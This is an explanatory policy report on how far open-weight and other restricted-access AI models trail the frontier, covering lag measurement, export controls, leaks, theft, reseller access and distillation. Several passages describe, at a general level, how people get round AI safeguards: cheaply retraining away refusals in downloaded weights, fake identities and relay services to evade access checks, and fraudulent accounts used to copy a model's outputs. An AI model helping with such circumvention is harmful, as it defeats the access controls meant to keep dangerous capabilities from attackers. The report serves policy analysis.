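# Whether access to only older AI models keeps rivals behind

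## The claim that a fixed lag is safe

The companies that build the strongest AI models run them on their own computers, sell access over the internet and can turn customers away. The United States government also limits which countries can buy the chips these models need. A number of states, companies and criminal groups therefore have no authorized access to the newest models. Instead, they use older models that developers have published for anyone to download or that someone has copied, stolen or leaked. Several policies assume that this is tolerable because an opponent who is always some months behind is manageable.

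On 3 December 2026 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic offers to the public, had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September, and by December its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. So anyone with the hardware to run Kimi had roughly the equal of the best public model from three months before.

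News from the same week suggests that a 93-day lag is short for some purposes. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that models they have not released had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The remedy is to move to newer standards based on different mathematics. Both companies had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. Ninety-three days from the statement is 8 March, less than halfway to the end of that period. The comparison is crude, and in one respect unfair, because a downloadable model would have to match the unreleased models that found the weaknesses, which is presumably harder than matching Claude Fable 5.2. The companies are also not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries, and they say the weaknesses are no immediate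 threat to the public.

### Lag and gap

The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Companies keep some of these models unreleased, so outsiders can usually measure a lag only against the *public frontier*, the best released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case followers are more than 93 days behind.

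A *closed model* is one that people can reach only through its developer's service. The developer sees the requests, can refuse them and can cut a user off. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), run them on their own machines and modify them. Nobody can recall the copies. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, describes release as a gradient, but who can be kept from a model depends on whether its weights can be downloaded.

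A *restricted actor* is a state, company or group that others try to keep from getting the newest models or chips. The term covers very different cases. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the best American chips can still train its own models, and some of those are now the best open-weight models. A gang that breaks into hospital networks trains no models and depends on those that others publish or fail to secure.

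Two quantities describe how far behind such an actor is, and people often treat them as one. The *lag* is how long ago the frontier had the ability that the follower has now. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment. Raschka's figures for the best Chinese and the best American open-weight model on 3 December show how the two can diverge.

| Model | Score | Lag | Gap to the leader's 368 |
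|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days | 31 points |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 days | 45 points |

A lag in days does not translate into a gap in points at a fixed rate, because the public frontier moves in jumps. Kimi is 93 days behind the leader and trails it by 31 points. Ergo is 177 days behind, nearly double Kimi's lag, but trails by 45 points, which is less than 50% more. Most of Ergo's gap comes from the first 93 days because the latest jump was a big one.

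The lag also grows as time passes. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Twenty-nine days later it was 93, though Kimi had not changed. In a month when nobody releases anything, the gap in ability stays the same while the lag grows by a day every day. Over longer periods, the lag can instead stay constant while the gap changes. A follower who stays three months behind the frontier falls further and further behind in ability if progress accelerates, and almost catches up if progress stalls.

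Both quantities depend on which ability one measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best hacking skills, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. According to a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi line, was comparable to the best American models, while a joint assessment by the US and UK governments concluded that it was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Both could be right if Moonshot meant general performance.

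A lag measures how long the follower took to reach a level the leader had already reached, but someone defending a system needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That time may be shorter or longer than the last lag. Counting 93 days from the cryptography statement assumes that the two are equal.

### What "safe" can mean

A general or a chief executive who calls a lag safe usually means that the rival stays clearly weaker, so the capability gap is what matters. ITIF, a Washington think tank, applies this reasoning to chips in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, belongs to a design family first released in 2022. Nvidia has since released much faster chips, so ITIF argues that selling the H200 to China does not squander America's main advantage.

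People who worry about terrorists use "safe" to mean that a particular dangerous ability stays out of reach, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A *capability threshold* is a fixed level of ability at which some harm becomes possible. Whether the follower has crossed it does not depend directly on how good the leader is. If the frontier passes the threshold in January and the follower stays exactly three months behind, the follower passes it in April. As long as the frontier keeps moving, a fixed lag can only delay the follower from gaining an ability, not prevent it.

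A lag can still be safe in the third sense if it gives people long enough to prepare, for example by replacing weak cryptography or stockpiling protective equipment before an engineered outbreak is likely. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) takes roughly this view of American technological monopolies in general. It argues that export controls on key components may prolong them, though not indefinitely, which helps give policymakers time. Whether the delay is long enough depends less on the models than on how quickly banks, hospitals and public agencies can change what they do, and most of them change slowly.

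In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why keeping a rival weaker is a very different job from keeping an ability out of its hands. The cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls dramatically once someone has reached it. A policy can therefore have a *frontier target*, which concerns whoever is at the top at the moment, or a *fixed-capability target*, which concerns everyone who can do a particular thing. A government with a frontier target has a small group to watch, because joining it is expensive. With a fixed-capability target, the group grows every year, since Toner estimates that a task often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in a laptop.

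Toner illustrates the difference with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a small bomb takes less and less uranium and enrichment to make. At first, inspectors can track the large stocks and big enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections become both more invasive and less effective. AI has developed this way, though nuclear technology did not, so Toner rejects a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards.

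Export controls on chips will not stop anyone from setting up eight processors in a basement, but they have a much better chance of limiting how many groups can assemble the hundreds of thousands of leading chips that a frontier model may take to train.

A good reply is that if the leader's models can defend against anything a weaker model can do, staying ahead would be enough, whichever thresholds the follower had crossed. Toner partly accepts this argument. A newer model might block an older one's hacking attempts, or help design a vaccine against a virus that an older one helped to make, and she expects this to work to some extent in some cases. The number of such cases matters a great deal. A better model can find a software flaw, but somebody still has to install the repair on every machine that runs the software, and a vaccine has to be produced and given to people before it protects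 anyone. Toner therefore treats the idea as a form of preparation, one use of what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability.

### The policies and the argument under them

At least three kinds of policy depend on a lag. The first is the sale of older chips. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the US government has considered applications to sell China the H200 and similar chips case by case. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Second, developers can hold back their newest model and release the previous generation's weights, on the reasoning that an old model adds little to what is already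 available. Third, they can give defenders a model first, so that defenders find the holes in software and networks before attackers have equally good tools.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the administration has defended the H200 sales as "strategic obsolescence", meaning that the United States sells chips that are powerful but out of date and keeps the best for itself. The H200 is two product generations behind. A rule that allows a rival chips two generations old, or last year's AI model, fixes the age of what the rival gets but not its ability, which rises each time the leader releases something new. Such a rule suits someone who wants the rival to stay weaker, but not someone who wants to keep a particular ability from the rival, because the rival will eventually get it.

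Put as an argument, the case for relying on a lag has four steps:

1. The lag holds steady.
2. A steady lag leaves a real capability gap.
3. That gap stops the thing people fear.
4. Where it only delays the thing, people use the time.

Not everyone needs all four. Someone who only wants to stay ahead of a competitor needs little more than a capability gap big enough to decide the contest, but someone worried about engineered viruses needs the rest too.

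Whether the lag is steady depends on how it is measured. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026) drew a line in June through the shrinking lag on the best-known index from Artificial Analysis and extended it to zero, which gave the date in the title. On that date, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a sister index. Dborin did not put much faith in the projection. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout. That is decent support for a steady lag, but only as an average over the recent past. Toner raises the possibility that somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, which could shrink the lag overnight without anyone training a new model.

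Mozilla fitted a curve to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The fit puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which means closed models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long. The difference matters for a job of eight to twelve hours, but below eight hours, in Mozilla's judgement, either model will do.

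The third step looks like the weakest part of the argument. A lag protects only against acts that the leader's model can carry out and the follower's cannot. If a fraud or a break-in takes a few hours of skilled work, a follower whose model can handle seven-hour tasks can already do it, even if the leader's model can handle twelve-hour tasks. Some thresholds may be well behind the frontier by now. In 2025 Toner judged that AI companies could already foresee models that help novices make known pathogens, and that the adaptation buffer for that ability had therefore begun. At the end of 2026, a lag of three or seven months goes back only to earlier that year, well after Toner's judgment.

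A delay helps only if people use it, and Toner thinks that using one well takes several large, urgent projects for each threat. She does not like the odds if several threats arrive together within a few years. Cryptography is a favourable case by comparison, because replacement standards already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect those standards. The two companies reported their findings to the US government, which has called on everyone to speed up the move to the new standards. Everyone else who relies on the old methods still has to switch, and the only timetable in the companies' statement is their own.

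## How restricted actors obtain older models

How old a follower's model is depends partly on how the follower got it. People whom Anthropic or OpenAI will not serve can download a published or leaked model, steal one, or pay a middleman for access to someone else's account. With enough of this access, they can also train their own model on the answers. A state intelligence service can try all of these methods.

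### Published weights

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is as capable as the developer's own. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone who has the weights can undo this with some further training at little cost.

A published model trails the frontier by its developer's own lag plus the time the developer waits before publishing. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares that wait for five models. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model. Moonshot opened paid access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day they were announced. The developer's lag is now usually longer than the wait. Commey cites a July finding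 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Someone who downloads a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that run large models. The smaller version of gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has. People who cannot run a large model themselves can rent access from a company that does. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Renting, unlike running a downloaded copy, lets a provider see the requests, but when many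 companies host the same model, a customer refused by one can go to another.

Developers often withhold training data and code, and Özcan and colleagues note that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without them. A downloader who wants next year's model therefore has to wait for someone to publish it.

Open-weight release is the only route that is legal, gives actors the complete model and cannot be reversed. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Stricter licences do not seem to help much, since Meta's terms prohibited military use but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

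In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's closed models Mythos and Fable because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could gain access to them, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). Both models were available again on 1 July. Nobody could switch off Kimi K3 in this way. Commey adds that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

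### Leaked and stolen weights

One of the two best-known leaks began in February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. By Meta's account, the largest version performed about as well as the best models Google and DeepMind had described in spring 2022, so its capabilities were about a year old when it leaked. It was also a raw model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so users had to do that training themselves.

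In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model that an early customer's employee had leaked. The uploaded copy's parameters had been rounded to save memory, which reduced its quality somewhat.

In both cases, the weights leaked after the company had shared them with outsiders. Neither leak gave anyone a frontier model, and Meta itself published LLaMA's successor a few months later.

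Theft could do much more damage, because a thief need not wait for a release. Someone who copied the weights of an unreleased model would be ahead of the public frontier on the day of the theft. *AI Security Priorities* describes weights as the end product of hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and engineering, so a thief gets the model's capabilities without doing the research. But the stolen model does not improve, and the thief has not learned how to make the next one and needs a large cluster to run a large model.

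*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful thief could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. That estimate looks too high for a rival who can already download a model three to seven months behind the best public models. By stealing a model, such a rival would gain those months plus however far the developer's private models are ahead of its public ones. Someone with no good model to download could gain years, but few people are in that position now.

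Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no documented theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. The known incidents involved other information. A former Google engineer was indicted in 2024 over AI trade secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 (newsletter writer attacksurfaceai, *Closing the AI Security Gap*).

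The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. attacksurfaceai judges that security at the frontier companies is roughly level 3 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a state with greater resources.

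### Resold and unauthorised access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so intermediaries supply it. According to Lawfare, they make fake IDs to pass identity checks. When that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete verification in person. Customers send their requests through a "transfer station", a relay that hides where the requests came from. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reported that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found such stations operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging service Telegram. They sell access at a fraction of the normal price. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the buyers, so most of this trade probably has nothing to do with weapons or espionage.

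Buyers who go through a reseller get the newest public model on the day it comes out, so they have no lag while the account works. They do not get the weights, so they cannot remove the safeguards or keep the model when the provider closes the account. The reseller can also read everything that passes through the relay, which should concern an intelligence service more than a student.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, only to a limited number of companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices,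 which other hackers had obtained from the training-data company Mercor.

Bloomberg's report relied on an unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, that it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. The group was reportedly not using Mythos for hacking. Nobody has reported that it obtained the weights, so this was unauthorized access rather than theft of the model. Still, the restriction was supposed to keep a dangerous model among selected companies, and it failed within a day against what seem to have been enthusiasts. A competent spy could presumably have gained the same access.

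### Copying through outputs

A company with enough borrowed access to a model can train its own model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. The company owns the new model's weights and can run them without anybody's permission. These weights differ from the original's, and the new model is unlikely to have the original's safeguards.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company can therefore start copying a new model within a day of its release, but the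 copy lags by the time needed to collect the answers and train on them.

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, as many as a busy programmer might send, which partly explains why providers have trouble spotting the accounts one at a time.

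The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory in September that named those four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying that Beijing ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to questions.

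Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls, and it says these campaigns strengthen the case for them. But it does give specifics, such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Large-scale copying probably took place, but it is harder to tell from the number of exchanges how much it contributed to the copiers' models.

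Copied capabilities can also spread through open-weight models. Moonshot, one of the companies accused of copying Claude, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If the accusations are right, a gang that could never have opened 24,000 accounts can get some of Claude's capabilities by downloading Kimi.

### Several routes at once

A restricted actor needs only one of these routes to work. Commey offers a simple way to calculate what that does to the wait. Suppose that each route delivers an adequate model at a constant yearly rate. A rate of 0.2 means that an actor with no other route would wait five years on average. If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them has delivered after *t* years is the product of the separate chances:

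e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × e^(−λ₃t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t)

Here λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are the rates of the three routes. The right-hand side has the same form as a single route whose rate is the sum of the three, so the rates add:

expected wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

If, hypothetically, theft occurs at a rate of 0.2 a year, copying through outputs at 0.5 and a rival's open-weight release at 1.0, the combined rate is 1.7 a year. The expected wait for the first of these is then 1/1.7 of a year, or about seven months.

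| Route closed | Sum of the remaining rates | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 7 months |
| Theft | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Copying through outputs | 1.2 | 10 months |
| A rival's release | 0.7 | 17 months |

Perfect security against theft would delay a restricted actor by one month, because the actor would probably get an adequate model some other way before stealing one. Preventing theft matters far more when theft is the only route. If no rival were about to publish a comparable model and nobody could copy the restricted model through its outputs, theft would take five years on average, and preventing it would keep the actor from ever getting the model.

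The time it takes to get the model also varies widely around the average. With all three routes open, the actor has about a one-in-three chance of getting the model within three months and an even chance within five, so a defender who plans on seven months will be late more often than not.

The real rates are unknown. As an illustration, Commey uses a combined rate of 0.95 a year across all routes for a well-resourced adversary, which gives a wait of just over a year. The paper lists the time such actors actually need as unmeasured.

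The formula assumes that the routes are independent, that their rates stay constant and that an actor either has an adequate model or has nothing. None of these assumptions holds very well.

Assuming that the routes are independent can make a block look either more or less effective than it is. If Chinese laboratories build their open-weight models partly on copied answers, blocking the copying also slows the releases. If it halved the release rate in the example, the remaining rates would sum to 0.7, and the wait would be 17 months instead of ten. But an actor who finds one route blocked can put more effort into the others. According to the September advisory, when a provider blocked one way in, the operators switched to another automatically. A model that holds the other rates fixed will then overstate the block's effect. Commey's model also leaves out actors who learn from one another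 or work together, even though a group that has stolen weights can pass them on.

A constant rate means that an actor who has already waited a year is no closer to obtaining a model than on the first day. That may be roughly right for theft, which depends on luck and on somebody's mistake, but it poorly describes a laboratory that releases a new model every few months. If a rival's adequate release always arrives after exactly six months, and theft, at a rate of 0.2 a year, is the only other route, the expected wait is about 5.7 months. Perfect security against theft adds only about nine days. When a follower is reliable enough, its release schedule determines nearly all of the lag.

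The assumption that access is all-or-nothing is least accurate for actors with few resources. Miqu was a degraded copy, and a rented Claude account comes with safeguards, so whether either is adequate depends on the task. Commey partly allows for this by adding a delay between the release of weights and their effective use. A laboratory with its own data centre could run Kimi K3 on 27 July, but a gang without 64 accelerators had to rent it from a provider that could read its requests, or wait for a smaller model that was just as good.

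## Measuring how far behind the followers are

In July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* how far Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was behind the best American models. The lag was five to seven weeks on one well-known index and four to five months on another. Both calculations are correct, but the result depends on the choice of scale, tests and rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

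### From scores to dates

Most analysts put all the models on one scale, take the best follower's score, find the first leading model that reached it, and count the days since that model came out. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index as the scale, because the firm changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from one version to the next. The first public closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and had grown to 93 days by December.

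The lag grows until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it can drop sharply. Raschka puts Kimi K3, the previous model, 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If no better open-weight model appeared before K3.1 Pro, the lag reached 194 days on 3 November and fell to 64 days the next day.

The followers' lag is therefore shortest on the day they release a model, so a two-month lag measured that day understates the average. If a follower is L days behind at each release and publishes a better model every T days, its lag grows from L to L + T between releases and averages L + T/2. Moonshot took 100 days to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro. If its next model takes as long, and nobody else publishes a better one first, the lag will average 64 + 50 = 114 days, or nearly four months.

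The lag also depends on the kind of access a user needs. K3 was 84 days behind for paying customers, who could use it eleven days before its weights were released, and 95 days behind for a group that needed the weights.

The follower's score also almost never equals any leader's, so the measured lag depends on which leader is used. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the older model and 4.4 from the newer one. Raschka's rule always picks the newer model, because it looks for the first leader to equal or beat the follower. scaling01 reports both numbers but prefers to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which gives 6.1 months. A trend line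 depends less on when individual models happened to be released, but it also smooths over any real break in the trend, which scaling01 concedes could be unfair to K3.

In a measurement published in May 2026, Epoch AI used a statistical test so that an open-weight model scoring slightly below a leading model could still count as level with it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent leader that was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recomputed the scores each time. It counted the open model as level if that model scored higher than the leader in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this test, and six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher than the leader's.

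Over the same months, the gap in ability averaged eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That interval is more than twice the four-month lag, probably partly because the rule about ties is lenient.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Some indexes are weighted averages of test scores, with weights that somebody chose. Epoch and the US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead estimate each model's ability with a method from school examinations called item response theory. The models are the pupils and the test tasks are the exam questions. In CAISI's version, the chance *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

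p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ). If one divides model A's odds by model B's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

odds of A / odds of B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

One number can therefore describe the gap between two models on every task, easy or hard, and models that took different tests can share a scale if the tests overlap enough. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had evaluated when the agency tested it in April (CAISI 2026). It scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 14 times out of 15.

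The formula treats ability as a single thing, but Kimi K3's results show that this is a rough simplification. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena, a result that contributed to the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. Of these, 24 tested vision or agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and none tested hacking or biology.

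Any single lag for K3 averages over strengths and weaknesses like these, so it depends a good deal on how the benchmarks are weighted. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems, both of which K3 is good at, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On that index K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days before it, which gives the figure of five to seven weeks. The ECI takes account of how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and there K3 scored level with the leading models of February or March.

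The ECI estimate was also uncertain. scaling01 computed it from a handful of early results and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's scores from May, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) is at about the bottom of that range and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) is at the top. The estimate was therefore consistent with a lag of anywhere from three to seven months.

### Public tests and hidden ones

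CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's published results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five subject areas, including two whose questions were not public. The scores below, from six of the nine, show where the difference arises.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
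| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (hidden) | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (mostly hidden) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |

On the two hidden benchmarks, DeepSeek's model is more than 30 points behind. Questions from public benchmarks end up in training data, and developers train their models on similar tasks because customers look at the scores. Developers of closed models do this too, but Epoch notes that open-weight models' scores tend to drop more when the questions are private, and gives this as one reason why its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

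A forum analysis from 2026 compared private and public benchmarks directly. It set thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually at every 5% of the score, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. Across about 110 crossings, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private figure may be a little high, because testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores worse.

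Leaked questions do not explain everything in the table. CTF-Archive is public, yet it has the widest gap. The school mathematics tests are now so easy for both models that they could hardly reveal a difference in ability. Tests on which everybody scores above 90% bring a follower's average closer to the leader's even if nobody has trained on the questions.

The pattern recurred with the next strong Chinese release, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in June 2026. Z.ai said the model was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 75% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, against 87% for Opus 4.8, and 42% on PortBench, against 61%. CAISI judged it level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

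Epoch also has a test that developers presumably do not prepare for, in which it shows models photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and asks about the assembly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

### The argument over CAISI's eight months

People will suspect bias when an American agency reports that a Chinese rival is eight months behind. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered the unfriendly reading that US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run. The commenter added that tests of agents are fragile, that an evaluator can tilt the result by overlooking faults that affect some models more than others, and that a Chinese government evaluation might well have reached the opposite result.

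CAISI can answer some of these objections. It committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty copy. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used the prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Only one of the two hidden benchmarks, PortBench, is the government's own, and the other, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation.

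A matching score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, is weak evidence that DeepSeek's model worked properly in PortBench or the hacking puzzles, where it had to use tools over many steps. CAISI also estimated the model's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. Each of the five subject areas counts equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench together carry about half the weight in DeepSeek's result. A fault in the set-up of those three would greatly affect that result, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to look for one.

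Still, any bias in CAISI's estimates is probably small. The forum analysis estimated a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks without using CAISI's results. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 only four months behind in hacking, the same figure that British evaluators got on their own short tasks. A lag of eight months looks about right for hard and unfamiliar work, but too long for the routine work that public benchmarks resemble.

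### Hacking

Measurements of hacking ability agree with each other more than measurements of general ability do. The UK AI Security Institute published the most detailed one, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

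The Institute also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the Institute estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new.

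GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a long one. A long attack takes many steps in sequence, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step is much less likely to finish. The Institute gives the long test less weight because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. Its overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

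Other estimates are close to this one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a special version of its index. Most of them test how well a model builds exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. In October, Barry used that index to estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Lyptus Research studied 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability they had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview about five months before. Anthropic sells a competing model and has an interest in warning about GLM-5.3, but its figure is close to the others.

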